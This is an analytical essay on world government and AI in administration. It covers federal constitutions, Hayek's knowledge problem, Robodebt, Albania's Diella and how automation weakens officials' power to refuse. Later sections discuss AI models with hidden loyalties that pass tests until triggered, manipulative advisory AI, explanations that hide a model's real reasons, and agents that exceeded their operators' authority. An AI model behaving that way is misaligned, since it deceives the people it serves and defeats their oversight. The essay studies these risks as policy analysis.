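Koenig-Archibugi notes that nearly every serious proposal for a world government is federal. The constitution would reserve most subjects for national and local governments, and the world government could not take them over on its own. Existing federations have tried several ways to enforce this division of powers.

The simplest limit on a central government is a list of its powers. The American constitution has one, which includes regulating trade between the states. In 1941 Roscoe Filburn, an Ohio farmer, grew more wheat than a federal quota allowed and meant to use much of it on his own farm. The Supreme Court ruled against him in 1942, reasoning that if many farmers did the same, they would buy less wheat and so affect the national market. After that Congress could regulate almost any activity as trade, and the Court did not strike down another federal law for exceeding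 the trade power until 1995. Also in 1942, Australia's central government took over income tax as a wartime measure, and the states have not levied one since. Somin cites the United States, Australia and Canada as federations whose centres grew. Canada is a poor example, because it was the exception in the study of federations by Dardanelli, Kincaid and their colleagues.

Another rule gives precedence to the lowest level of government that can do the job. The EU calls this subsidiarity, and Cabrera would apply it worldwide. Since 2009, national parliaments have been able to object to a proposed EU law on this ground, and if about a third of them do, the European Commission must reconsider it. This had happened three times by 2016. The Commission withdrew one proposal, on the right to strike, and kept the other two. The rule is hard to apply because it is seldom clear whether a lower level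 of government could do a job well enough, and the body that decides usually belongs to the higher one.

A second chamber can protect the member governments from a majority of the people. Each American state has two senators, so a voter in Wyoming has about 67 times as much weight in the Senate as one in California. Since 1913 voters have elected senators directly, so state legislatures are no longer represented there. Germany's upper house consists of the state governments themselves, with three to six votes each depending on population. More than half of federal laws needed its consent before a reform in 2006, and about two-fifths have since. Such a chamber protects member governments well as long as they control their seats, but it also lets a minority block laws that most people want. If a world government had a chamber like the American Senate, countries with less than 4% of the world's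 people could stop any law.

The last protection is a right to secede. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in 1991 that constitutions should not include one, because regions would use the threat of leaving to extract favours and the majority would hesitate to invest in places that might leave. Few constitutions include one. Ethiopia's, adopted in 1995, gives the right to every "nation, nationality and people", but this did not prevent a war between the federal government and the Tigray region from 2020 to 2022 that killed hundreds of thousands of people. A similar right has worked better in St Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean federation of two islands, where Nevis may leave if two-thirds of its voters agree. In 1998 about 62% voted to leave, so Nevis stayed.

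Canada's constitution does not mention secession. After Quebec came within about one percentage point of voting for independence in 1995, the Supreme Court ruled that the province could not leave unilaterally, but that the rest of the country would have to negotiate if a clear majority voted to leave on a clear question. A world constitution could likewise set a high threshold for secession and require negotiation if a vote met it. The departing country would still have to trust the union it was leaving. When the Soviet Union broke up, thousands of its nuclear warheads were in Ukraine. Ukraine had sent them to Russia by 1996, after Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea in 2014.

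## Whether AI could do the work of governing

A world government would need somebody to do its daily work, whatever voting system it chose. The European Union leaves most of this work to its member states. Its institutions employ about 60,000 people for a population of 450 million, because national officials collect the taxes, inspect the farms and pay the benefits. A world government could do the same, but it would then depend on officials who might obey somebody else, as Soviet officials did in 1991. If it used AI for its daily operations, it could do more of the work centrally.

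That work has four parts: gathering information, choosing policy, administering individual cases and enforcing the rules. Governments already use AI for some of each.

### Hayek's knowledge problem

Long before AI existed, economists argued about whether a central authority could gather enough information to govern well. In the 1920s and 1930s, they debated whether a socialist planning board could run an economy as efficiently as markets do. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, the Austrian-born economist Friedrich Hayek (1945) granted that a board with all the relevant facts would face only a problem of logic. But he thought no board could have all those facts, because the knowledge is scattered among many people, incomplete and often contradictory.

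Hayek accepted that experts might know the science best, but he was concerned with knowledge of "the particular circumstances of time and place", such as a shipper's knowledge of which steamer is about to sail half empty. This knowledge cannot reach the centre through statistics, because officials compile them by adding together things that differ in place and quality, which loses details that a decision may depend on. Hayek concluded that planners had to leave such decisions to the "man on the spot".

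A person making a local decision knows little about the rest of the world but can learn enough from prices. If a tin mine closes somewhere, tin becomes more expensive, and thousands of firms use less of it without knowing why the price rose.

A world government need not plan the economy, and most federalists do not want it to. It would still face Hayek's problem whenever it wrote rules for places it did not know. His argument suggests a way to write such rules with less information. If it cut carbon emissions by ordering each factory to install particular equipment, it would have to understand every factory. If it charged for each tonne of carbon instead, it would only have to measure emissions, and owners could look for the cheapest way to reduce them. The EU has done this with power stations and heavy industry since 2005.

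### The reply from computation

The Polish economist Oskar Lange argued in the 1930s that a planning board could imitate a market by trial and error, raising the price of anything that ran short and lowering the price of anything that piled up. In *The Computer and the Market* (1967), he wrote that a computer could now solve the equations in less than a second, and that the market looked like "a computing device of the preelectronic age". He conceded that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would have to check their forecasts against what people bought.

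Computers have become much faster since then, but people still have to supply the data. Soviet factory managers had a reason to understate what they could produce, because a good year raised their target for the next, and a faster computer would have used the same false figures.

### Why AI may favour the centre

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens the case for leaving decisions to people on the spot. They say it can turn knowledge that people could never write down into data that anyone can copy, and that it lets the centre process far more information than human managers could.

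Some companies moved local decisions to headquarters before modern AI. In the 1980s the American bakery chain Mrs. Fields Cookies built a system at headquarters to tell each shop when to mix dough, how many staff to call in and when to hand out free samples. Walmart linked its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers came to choose what each store would stock.

The two economists compare a headquarters that owns all the shops with local managers who own their own. Their model has four quantities:

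- N is the number of local managers.
- K is the number of shops whose information headquarters can process.
- λ is the factor by which central coordination multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort.
- α is the share of that value a manager could produce without headquarters, from 0 to 1.

If the managers are all alike, central ownership is certain to produce more when:

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

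Suppose there are 100 shops and α is 0.5. If headquarters can process information from only 20 shops, centralisation is always better in the model when λ is above about 7.6. If AI lets headquarters process information from all 100, that threshold falls to about 1.5. Centralisation can also be better below these thresholds.

The answer is different if managers cannot pass on their local knowledge. Headquarters then gains nothing by owning the shops, and managers have less reason to learn if it does own them. A café manager who owns her ovens profits from knowing what the neighbourhood likes to eat, even if she falls out with the chain. District officials who only passed data to a world government might likewise lose interest in their districts.

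In his reply, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, the economist Avi Goldfarb points out that headquarters also has knowledge that is hard to copy, such as how to run a supply chain or a marketing campaign. AI could pass this to a local restaurant owner, who might then not need the chain. A small country could similarly use AI to get expertise in tax law and economics as good as any world agency's. Goldfarb also questions drawing conclusions about whole economies from a model of a firm. A café manager can resign, and a badly run chain can go bankrupt, but neither check would apply to a world government.

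Which side is right probably depends on who has the best AI. Goldfarb's argument works if many people and governments can use systems of about the same quality. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's argument would be stronger if the centre kept much better systems for itself.

### What stays out of reach

Some knowledge is hard to put into data. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* gives the example of a bank manager who judges a business owner partly by his posture, the rhythm of his speech and how he has changed since their last meeting. She could not list these cues if asked. The essay also gives the planner's reply, that a model could learn the same cues from video without her experience. People used to cite driving as a skill that nobody could write down, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several cities. The difficulty of collecting such knowledge may therefore be temporary.

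AI systems have trouble with rare cases because they learn best from examples that occur often. A world government would have more examples of some rare cases than a single state would, since something that happens to one person in a million happens to about 8,300 people worldwide. But collecting data from the rest of the world would not give it more examples of the grazing customs of a single valley.

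People may also hide what they know. Farmers who expect a tax on their harvest have a reason to under-report it, and better software does not change that. The writer Luke Drago notes that populations have often resisted planners who tried to monitor them, because they saw that they would lose power. A government could respond with more surveillance, but this would reduce everyone's privacy.

Some knowledge does not exist until people act. Nobody knows exactly which policies voters will put up with, or whether a new kind of school will work, until somebody tries them, so more data about the present would help only a little.

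### Choosing policy

AI can do much of the paperwork that goes into a policy. In 2025 a British government tool called Consult sorted more than 2,000 replies to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures into themes, and the government reported that the results nearly matched those of its own officials.

The United Arab Emirates, a federation of seven monarchies, wants to go much further. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office that would use AI to draft laws and suggest amendments, drawing on existing laws, court rulings and data about public services. The prime minister, Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, said this would make lawmaking 70% faster. The government also announced that an AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Abu Dhabi, the largest emirate, plans to spend 13 billion dirhams (about $3.5 billion) to automate all its government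 processes by 2027.

These are the government's own plans and targets. The 70% was a forecast, and a law written faster is not necessarily better. Ministers in the Emirates do not need to win elections, so they can adopt such a system without persuading voters that it would serve them well.

Drafting a law is easier than deciding what it should achieve. Lange noted that a computer could not plan until somebody gave it an objective, such as the fastest growth in national income. A world climate law would have to weigh methane emissions from Vietnamese rice fields against emissions from heating Canadian homes with gas. AI could estimate what each option would cost and whom it would hurt, and could summarise what millions of people said they wanted. But it could not discover how much a Vietnamese farmer's income should count against a Canadian's heating bill, because that is a choice about values.

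### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania has made the best-known claim for AI in public administration. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama gave the title of minister to Diella, a chatbot that helped citizens use the state's online services. He said it would help make public tenders "100% free of corruption", according to Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement*.

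More than a year later, Diella is still mostly a chatbot. In September 2026 the head of the procurement agency said the project was in development and officials had only just finished drafting its technical specifications, according to ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026). The planned role is also more modest than the title of minister suggests. Diella would help officials draft tender terms, set conditions for bidders, fix a maximum price and check documents, and a human expert would approve each step, as DESIblitz reports.

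In November Rama presented a central purchasing system in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second AI system, Gjoni, and promised that anyone with concerns could check the process by hand, according to Albeu's *After "Diella," "Gjoni" is created*. The economy minister hopes to bring AI into procurement by the autumn of 2027, according to the Media and Information Agency's *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike*. Diella has been used more as a guide to public services, with more than 3 million interactions and over 160,000 documents, according to government figures in 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*.

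Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that built Diella. They suspect its managers of rigging tenders worth tens of millions of euros in return for bribes, and the agency's director is under house arrest. ABC Color reports no sign that anyone used Diella to rig tenders. But impartial software would give little protection if corrupt officials wrote its specifications or chose its data.

Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to annul parts of the decrees that created the post. The judges rejected the request in October 2026 and published their reasons on 9 November. They described Diella as a platform with no legal personality that cannot act independently, according to Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026). They added that using a technical tool cannot create, extend or transfer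 an official's legal powers. The official or public body stays responsible for anything done through AI, according to 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për "Diellën* (2026). ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* notes that the ruling did not confirm that the appointment was constitutional, because the majority found that the Court had no jurisdiction over the complaint.

### Two failures of automated administration

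Software much simpler than Diella has already harmed hundreds of thousands of people. Between 2015 and 2019 the Australian government automated its search for overpaid benefits, in a scheme known as Robodebt. People on benefits reported their income every two weeks, but the tax office had only yearly totals. The software divided the yearly total by 26 and compared the result with the income each person had reported.

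Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job, claimed benefits and truthfully reported no income. The software averaged her A$26,000 total over the whole year, which gave A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those when she was out of work, and calculated that she owed money. She then had to prove otherwise, perhaps with payslips from years earlier. Officials had previously checked such cases with employers.

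The Federal Court found in 2021 that the government had unlawfully claimed A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected A$751 million of that from about 381,000 of them. The government repaid the money, and in 2025 agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. A royal commission heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model that learned from past cases to score claims for childcare benefit by their risk of error or fraud, and a foreign nationality could raise the score. Officials investigated the claims with the highest scores. If they found a mistake, even a missing signature, they often demanded the whole year's benefit back, which could be tens of thousands of euros. Many parents lost their homes or jobs. Child protection authorities took more than 2,000 of the families'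 children into care, though it is unclear how many would have stayed at home without the debts. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021 and has recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims.

A modern AI system would probably have spotted the flaw in Robodebt's averaging, but that might not have been enough, because people had already pointed it out. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that the method would need a change in the law, and the department went ahead without one. In 2017 a tribunal member ruled against the method in several cases. The department did not appeal, so no higher court considered the question, and the scheme ran for two more years. In the Netherlands the highest administrative court upheld the harsh repayment rule until 2019. Both schemes ended because journalists, lawyers and members of parliament kept pursuing them.

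### Enforcing rules

Governments have gone furthest with AI in surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) compared systems from six countries, including number-plate cameras in the United States, facial recognition vans in Britain, and a Chinese police platform in Xinjiang. They found that democracies and autocracies had many of the same weaknesses. For example, rules on human oversight achieve little if the people using a system do not follow them.

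The Xinjiang platform combines data from checkpoints, phones and police files, and picks out people for officers to investigate. According to a Chinese government document that journalists published in 2019, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang during one week of June 2017, and officials sent 15,683 of them to detention camps. The platform found the suspects quickly, but thousands of police and guards still had to detain them, which is one reason why the loyalty of police and guards matters to any government.

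The Israeli army's Lavender system marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly a tenth of cases. The army disputes this account and says its analysts checked each target independently. If the officers are right, a person approved each strike, but the system often chose the target in effect.

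A world government would probably have more use for AI that checks companies and states than for AI that selects people. Satellites already detect methane leaks and illegal fishing, and software can search the images faster than any team of inspectors. But finding a violation is easier than stopping it, and better detection would not give a world government a way to make a powerful state comply.

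### How reliable AI is

Many government tasks involve a series of steps, any of which can go wrong. An asylum decision may require someone to translate an interview, check the applicant's route, compare the story with reports from the country, apply the law and write out the reasons. If a system completes each of 20 steps correctly 99% of the time, and nobody corrects its mistakes, it gets the whole task right only about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

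| Success at each step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real systems can do better than this because they can check their work and try again, or worse if an early mistake makes later ones more likely.

To measure reliability, METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models, times skilled people on software tasks and estimates how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls to a given level. In late 2025 METR estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 would succeed half the time on tasks that take a person 4 hours and 49 minutes, and 80% of the time on tasks that take about 27 minutes.

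The figures have risen quickly. In May 2026 METR put the 50% horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a later Anthropic model, at no less than 16 hours, the most its current tests can reliably measure. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that the 80% horizon doubles about every four months. At that rate it would have grown from 27 minutes to about three and a half hours by late 2026.

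Even an 80% success rate would be far too low for deciding who receives a pension. METR's tasks also suit AI better than most government work does, because a computer can check whether a program runs but can't check an asylum decision in the same way. Another concern is that in 2026, AI agents from more than one company exceeded the authority their operators had given them.

At a large scale, even a small error rate produces many mistakes. A government that made a billion decisions with 99.9% accuracy would get a million of them wrong, more than twice the number of people whom Robodebt wrongly pursued. If each mistake took an official one working day to correct, about 4,500 officials could correct them all in a year, which is a small staff for a world government. Finding the million mistakes among the billion decisions would be harder, especially when the people affected cannot read the decision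 letter or do not know that they can appeal.

AI should be compared with human officials, who also make mistakes. In 2024 American states' overpayments and underpayments of food aid added up to about 11% of the total paid. An AI system could be much less accurate than 99.9% and still improve on that. But people would need to be able to find and reverse its errors, which was difficult with Robodebt.

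### One model for every country

Different officials tend to make different mistakes. A strict tax inspector in one town does not affect a lenient one in another. If one AI model handled every region's cases, the same flaw would appear everywhere at once.

Suppose each of 193 countries has its own system, and each system has a 1% chance of a disastrous failure in any year. On average, about two countries a year will suffer one, and the other 191 can send help and learn from it. The chance of more than ten failing in the same year is below one in 100,000. Now suppose all 193 share a single system with the same 1% risk. The average is still about two failures a year, but in practice nothing goes wrong for most of a century, and then every country fails together.

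Something like this happened on a small scale in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines, hospitals and banks around the world on the same day.

A world government could use models from several companies to guard against errors, but the protection would be limited because different models often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models and found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. One likely reason is that developers train their models on much of the same text.

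Differences between countries also protect people and help governments to learn. In the late 1950s West Germany, Britain and many other countries allowed companies to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors gave to pregnant women. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve it without better evidence of safety. The drug caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 babies worldwide, but very few were American. A single world regulator might have refused the drug everywhere, as Kelsey did in the US, or approved it everywhere. If every country had sold it, nobody could have compared birth defects in countries with and without the drug.

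This adds to Hanson's worry that a world government could make one disastrous choice for everyone, because such a government might also find it harder to discover its mistake. It could try to replace the lost comparisons between countries by testing new policies in randomly chosen regions. Randomised trials are better evidence than accidental differences between countries, and AI could help to run hundreds of them. But the rulers would have to withhold policies they believed in from some regions, and publish the results when those policies failed. A federal world government would keep more real variety in policy, provided that its members did not all rely on the same AI model for advice.

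### Danaher's objection

AI systems might one day be accurate, varied and easy to correct. The Irish philosopher John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), raised an objection that would still apply. He used "algocracy" to mean rule by algorithms, and adapted an argument that the philosopher David Estlund had made against rule by experts. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A public decision is legitimate only if the people it binds can take part in making it and can understand the reasons for it.
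2. Some algorithms find patterns so complicated that neither citizens nor officials can follow them.
3. Governments will want to rely on these algorithms because they often produce better results.
4. The more governments do so, the less people can take part or understand, so better results come at the price of legitimacy.

Danaher considered whether people could refuse to use such systems, or adapt to them by keeping a human in charge or making the systems easier to interpret. He doubted that either would work well. Refusing would mean giving up the systems' benefits, and a human supervisor who cannot follow a system's reasoning can only approve it or guess.

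He was writing before chatbots could explain themselves in fluent prose, but their explanations can leave out the real reasons for an answer. Miles Turpin and colleagues (2023) gave language models sample questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A even when it was wrong, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. A citizen could receive a clear and polite explanation that had little to do with why the system had turned her down.

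The best reply is that human government does not meet Danaher's standard either. Nobody can observe a minister's reasoning, and the reasons judges give may not be their real ones. People accept decisions from officials whose reasoning they cannot see because the rules are public, the stated reasons have to fit the facts of the case, and an independent court can overturn the result. An opaque system could work under the same conditions if the government published the rules, recorded the facts the system relied on, and let a human tribunal decide the case afresh.

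Such a system would be easier to check than an official in one respect. An auditor could submit the same childcare claim a thousand times, varying only the parent's nationality, and see whether the score changed, which nobody can do with a tax inspector. If outsiders had been able to run this test on the Dutch model in 2013, they could have found the discrimination years before the scandal broke.

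This reply still needs a person to answer for the system. Speaking about Diella, the Albanian lawyer Sokol Hazizaj told DW that a minister is accountable to citizens in a way that no algorithm can be. The Constitutional Court answered that the official who uses the system remains responsible. That works when an official applies rules written by an elected parliament, because a court can compare the decision with the rules. It works much less well if the AI also chooses the policy. A court can check whether a childcare claim met the conditions, but it has no rule for checking how much poverty today is worth accepting to prevent a degree of warming in 2100.

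## Who holds power when AI replaces officials and soldiers

A government needs officials to carry out its decisions, and a court that overturns one needs officials to obey the ruling. No ruler can collect every tax, guard every prison and search every house alone. Thousands of people do this work, and they can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. The sixteenth-century French writer Étienne de La Boétie concluded that a tyrant has only the power that people give him. A government that ran its core operations with AI would need fewer willing people, and more would depend on who instructs the AI systems.

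### Leipzig and Moscow

In the autumn of 1989, people in the East German city of Leipzig marched every Monday for political reform. About 70,000 came on 9 October, although the government had assembled some 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, and many expected a massacre like the one in Beijing four months earlier. Some militiamen had refused to report for duty, and three local party officials joined the conductor Kurt Masur in an appeal for calm, broadcast over the city's loudspeakers. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting regional party chief, asked Berlin for instructions, got no clear answer and ordered his forces to hold back. The Berlin Wall opened a month later.

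The coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 failed in a similar way. Its leaders included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the Soviet security service, and they sent tanks into Moscow. Boris Yeltsin, Russia's elected president, held out in the parliament building with a crowd around it. The plotters wanted Alpha, a KGB commando unit, to storm the building at night. Alpha's officers expected many civilians to die and, by their own later accounts, refused. They had fought in Vilnius that January and felt that the country's leaders had left them to take the blame. Some tank crews had already gone over to Yeltsin. The defence minister withdrew his troops the next day.

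These people probably acted as much out of fear for themselves as out of conscience. Hackenberg did not want to order a massacre on his own authority, and Alpha's men did not want to answer for one. Even so, people who might have to answer for carrying out an order have a reason to think about it before they obey.

This check often fails. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his army against the protesters and went to prison for five years. Other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed hundreds of people, possibly thousands. Officials have also used their discretion to block justice. In 1957 the governor of Arkansas used the state's National Guard to keep nine black students out of a school in Little Rock, and President Eisenhower sent soldiers to get them in. A world government that wanted to protect minorities from local majorities might prefer officials who simply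 followed the law.

Still, refusal by officials and soldiers seems to matter a great deal to whether governments survive. The political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied 323 campaigns to overthrow governments or gain territory between 1900 and 2006. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded about twice as often as violent ones, and did much better when members of the security forces changed sides. Some of the link between defections and success may exist because soldiers are more likely to desert a government that already looks weak.

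### How automation removes the check

Controlling a population through human officials takes an enormous staff. In 1989 East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees for 16.4 million people, or one for every 180. It also had roughly twice as many informants. At the same ratio of employees to people, a world government would need 46 million secret police, any of whom might disobey because of family ties, their own opinions or a bribe.

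Software could do much of the watching. A person speaks about 16,000 words a day, or around 7.8 million tokens a year (tokens are the word fragments that language models process). At ten cents per million tokens, a price companies already charged for small models in 2025, processing everything one person said in a year would cost 78 cents. For 8.3 billion people, the total would be about $6.5 billion, a little under twice the UN's regular budget. This estimate leaves out the cost of microphones, transcription and acting on the results, but it suggests that the number of police would no longer limit how many people a government could watch.

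Automation could weaken people's power to refuse in stages, even if no leader planned it:

1. The government automates office work to save money. The clerks who might have noticed an illegal order, and told a journalist, lose their jobs.
2. The officials who remain have less to bargain with. Tax inspectors who go on strike can cut off a government's revenue. A few supervisors of a program that assesses taxes probably can't, since the program would keep running.
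3. Refusal stops spreading from one person to another, because AI systems fill some of the places in the chain.
4. Police and armies replace people with cameras, drones and robots, so each remaining officer controls more force.
5. A leader who wants to break the law then has to win over only the few people who control the AI systems.

The third step can happen long before automation is complete. In 1978 the American sociologist Mark Granovetter explained riots with a simple model that also fits refusals. Suppose that in a group of 100 soldiers, one would refuse an order to shoot whatever the others did, another would refuse if one other soldier had, another if two had, and so on, up to a soldier who would refuse only if all 99 others had. Each refusal sets off the next, and in the end nobody shoots. If an obedient robot replaces the soldier who would have refused after two others, only two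 soldiers refuse. The next soldier would need to see three refusals, so he and the other 96 obey, and replacing one soldier in a hundred has removed the check. Real soldiers' thresholds are not so evenly spaced, but the model shows why a half-automated army could behave very differently from a human one.

AI systems need electricity, replacement chips, engineers and repair workers, so the people who provide these would gain the power to refuse to cooperate. There would be fewer of them than there were soldiers and clerks, and most would not see an order. A technician who keeps a data centre cool would have no way of knowing that one of its programs had cancelled a city's food payments.

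### AI-enabled coups

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in the Forethought paper *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could let one person or a small group seize power, even in an established democracy. They identify three risk factors.

| Risk factor | Who could exploit it | Main remedy they propose |
|---|---|---|
| AI workforces loyal to leaders | Heads of government, military commanders | Rules that government AI must follow the law, whoever gives the order |
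| Hidden loyalties | Leaders of AI projects | Independent audits that look for such loyalties |
| Exclusive access to the best systems | Senior people in an AI project or a government | Sharing those systems with several independent groups |

A leader with a loyal AI workforce would not have to hide illegal orders from it. Davidson told Gultasli, in *Superintelligent AI Could Be Used to Undermine Democracy or Entrench Authoritarian Power*, that if a US president ordered illegal mass surveillance today, officials would question the order and delay carrying it out. Developers could build AI for "complete obedience", and he compared this to a gun, which fires no matter whom it is aimed at. He expects governments to replace staff with AI anyway, because it will look cheaper and more efficient.

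An AI system with a hidden loyalty would pass its tests and work normally until it received a signal or the moment suited whoever had built in the loyalty. If developers used the system to help train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and they might end up in an army. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the British careers charity 80,000 Hours, adds that a foreign state could plant such a loyalty or hack many military systems at once.

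Exclusive access to the best AI would give a small group better strategy, weapons research, hacking and persuasion than everybody else combined. The American project to build the atomic bomb had to recruit and pay a workforce that peaked at 130,000 people. Such a group could attempt something on that scale with hardly any staff.

The argument depends on capabilities AI does not yet have. A few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a country, as 80,000 Hours notes, but mostly because they persuaded the rest of the army to stay out. Coups in mature democracies are extremely rare. Armies also test their weapons and may be slow to hand command to software, although a war or an arms race could hurry them.

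Plotters would take a serious risk themselves. A reader commenting on *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of the paper on the online forum LessWrong, points out that people who seize power with AI have to trust it, because they cannot easily use other people to control it at the same time. If the system's real goals differed from theirs, they would unintentionally have carried out an AI takeover. Although this risk is no comfort to anyone else, it might deter a careful plotter.

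### A body with nobody above it

As Bostrom feared, a bad world government would face no pressure from abroad, unlike a dictator in one country. Sanctions and foreign courts often fail to remove such a dictator, but they give his officials a reason to worry about the future.

Outside courts have restrained the UN Security Council as well. In October 2001 the Council's sanctions committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, as a supporter of al-Qaeda. The EU froze his assets, and nobody showed him the evidence. In 2008 the EU's Court of Justice struck down the freeze as it applied to him, because he had no chance to defend himself. The next year the Council appointed an ombudsperson to review such listings, and it removed Kadi from the list in 2012. No court within the UN could have given him the relief he won in 2008, which came from European judges who did not answer to the Council.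 If Kadi had faced a world government, its own judges would have made the final decision.

A world body could reproduce all three risk factors that Davidson and his colleagues describe, with fewer outsiders to notice. Its AI workforce would take instructions from whoever could amend the governing text. If an executive board could do that by simple majority, a few governments could gain control of the whole administration in one meeting. In 1991 the Soviet republics could hold back taxes because local officials obeyed them. Software run from the centre might instead collect taxes directly from banks and companies.

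AI systems with a hidden loyalty to one company might give it power without a coup. 80,000 Hours imagines a company called Apex AI that wins three of the nine seats on a government council controlling all American AI. Apex also supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers. The advisers draft most proposals and assess the options, always leaning slightly towards Apex. When the president tries to block an Apex merger, the council's economic forecasts predict collapse, and he drops the idea. The bias is too subtle for weaker AI models to detect. Members of a world council who all took advice from one company's model would be open to the same manipulation.

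Exclusive access could arise from a sensible safety decision. Anthropic held back general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was so good at hacking, which kept the model from criminals but left its abilities with a small group. Davidson also worries that a company or public agency could improve its algorithms very quickly without outsiders knowing, whereas a new data centre is easy to see.

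He also expects fast progress to tempt people to let one trusted leader decide for them. If political crises unfolded ten times faster, a government that needed ten days for a decision would in effect need a hundred. He would rather give AI to the slow institutions. Britain and Germany, for example, could explain their needs to AI systems that would work through thousands of possible arms agreements in a day and leave both governments to approve the result.

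A world body would have one advantage over a national government because its members would distrust each other. Dozens of governments would have a motive to look for a rival's hidden influence, which is more scrutiny than most presidents face. But they would need their own experts and their own AI, good enough to recognise that influence.

### States that no longer need their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose power without anyone plotting to take it. People influence their governments openly, by voting and protesting, but also because governments need them to work, pay taxes, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. Kulveit and colleagues think this second influence may be the stronger one, and that people overlook it because they have never lived without it.

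They give mass schooling as an example. States that needed skilled workers and motivated soldiers had a reason to pay for education and extend political rights. They argue that this investment helped turn the dictatorships in South Korea and Taiwan into democracies within about two generations.

AI could end governments' dependence on their citizens in several areas at once. If AI systems produced most of the wealth, governments could tax the companies that owned them and would have less reason to keep people educated and productive. Automated security forces would not sympathise with protesters, and software might detect a protest before it started. Laws that AI drafted and interpreted could become too complicated for anyone to use without AI.

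Each government would have reasons to replace officials and soldiers with AI. Rival states might automate first, machines would cost less than officials, and AI systems, if they stayed under control, would not take bribes or build up their own power bases. Efforts to protect people in one area might fail because of changes in others. A parliament could try to preserve jobs, for instance, but companies grown rich from AI would have more money to lobby it.

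*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith and two co-authors, presents a model that helps explain why a government's behaviour might change. In this model, a leader stays in power by keeping a group of essential supporters happier than a rival could. Whether everyone else benefits depends on how large that group is.

Suppose a leader can spend $1 billion either on a clean water system worth $2,000 to each citizen or on direct payments to supporters. If the leader needs a million supporters, direct payments give each only $1,000, so the water system keeps them happier, and the whole country gets clean water. If AI cut the number of necessary supporters to 10,000, each could receive $100,000, and the leader would have no political reason to build the water system. Direct payments become the better way to keep supporters happy when the leader needs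 fewer than 500,000 of them, which is the cost of the system divided by its value to each person.

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest existing comparison. Their governments can pay the army and the elite without taxing the public much, and many are autocracies. Whether oil causes this is disputed. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over long periods and found no general tendency for growing oil income to make them less democratic. Norway was a democracy when it found oil in 1969 and has remained one. Venezuela was also a democracy with oil for decades but no longer is. These cases suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government doesn't depend on its taxpayers, provided the institutions already existed.

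Retired people are another difficulty for the theory. They mostly do not work or fight, and they pay less tax than workers do, yet pensions and health care for older people take up about a third of American federal spending. Their votes seem to be enough to secure that spending. The likely reply is that votes count only while the people with weapons accept election results, and today those people are soldiers with parents and pensions of their own.

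*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual accounts, including Kulveit's, for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose power. This assumption needs more support than it usually gets, because advanced chips depend on stable electricity, trade and contracts. If a government let its society decay, its AI might stop improving. That would slow the loss of power, but it would not return power to citizens if existing AI systems could already keep order.

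People can rely on AI without losing power. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may still have effective rights to decide, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can change the arrangement. By that test, a small country that buys tax software and can switch to another supplier has given up little, but a province of a world government might have no other supplier.

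A world government would be especially vulnerable because, like the UN, it would start without the mutual dependence that taxes create between a government and its people. A levy on AI companies would be a convenient way to fund it, but then it would never have needed ordinary people's money. A small tax on everyone would be more expensive to collect, but the public could withhold it.

### Evidence from surveillance

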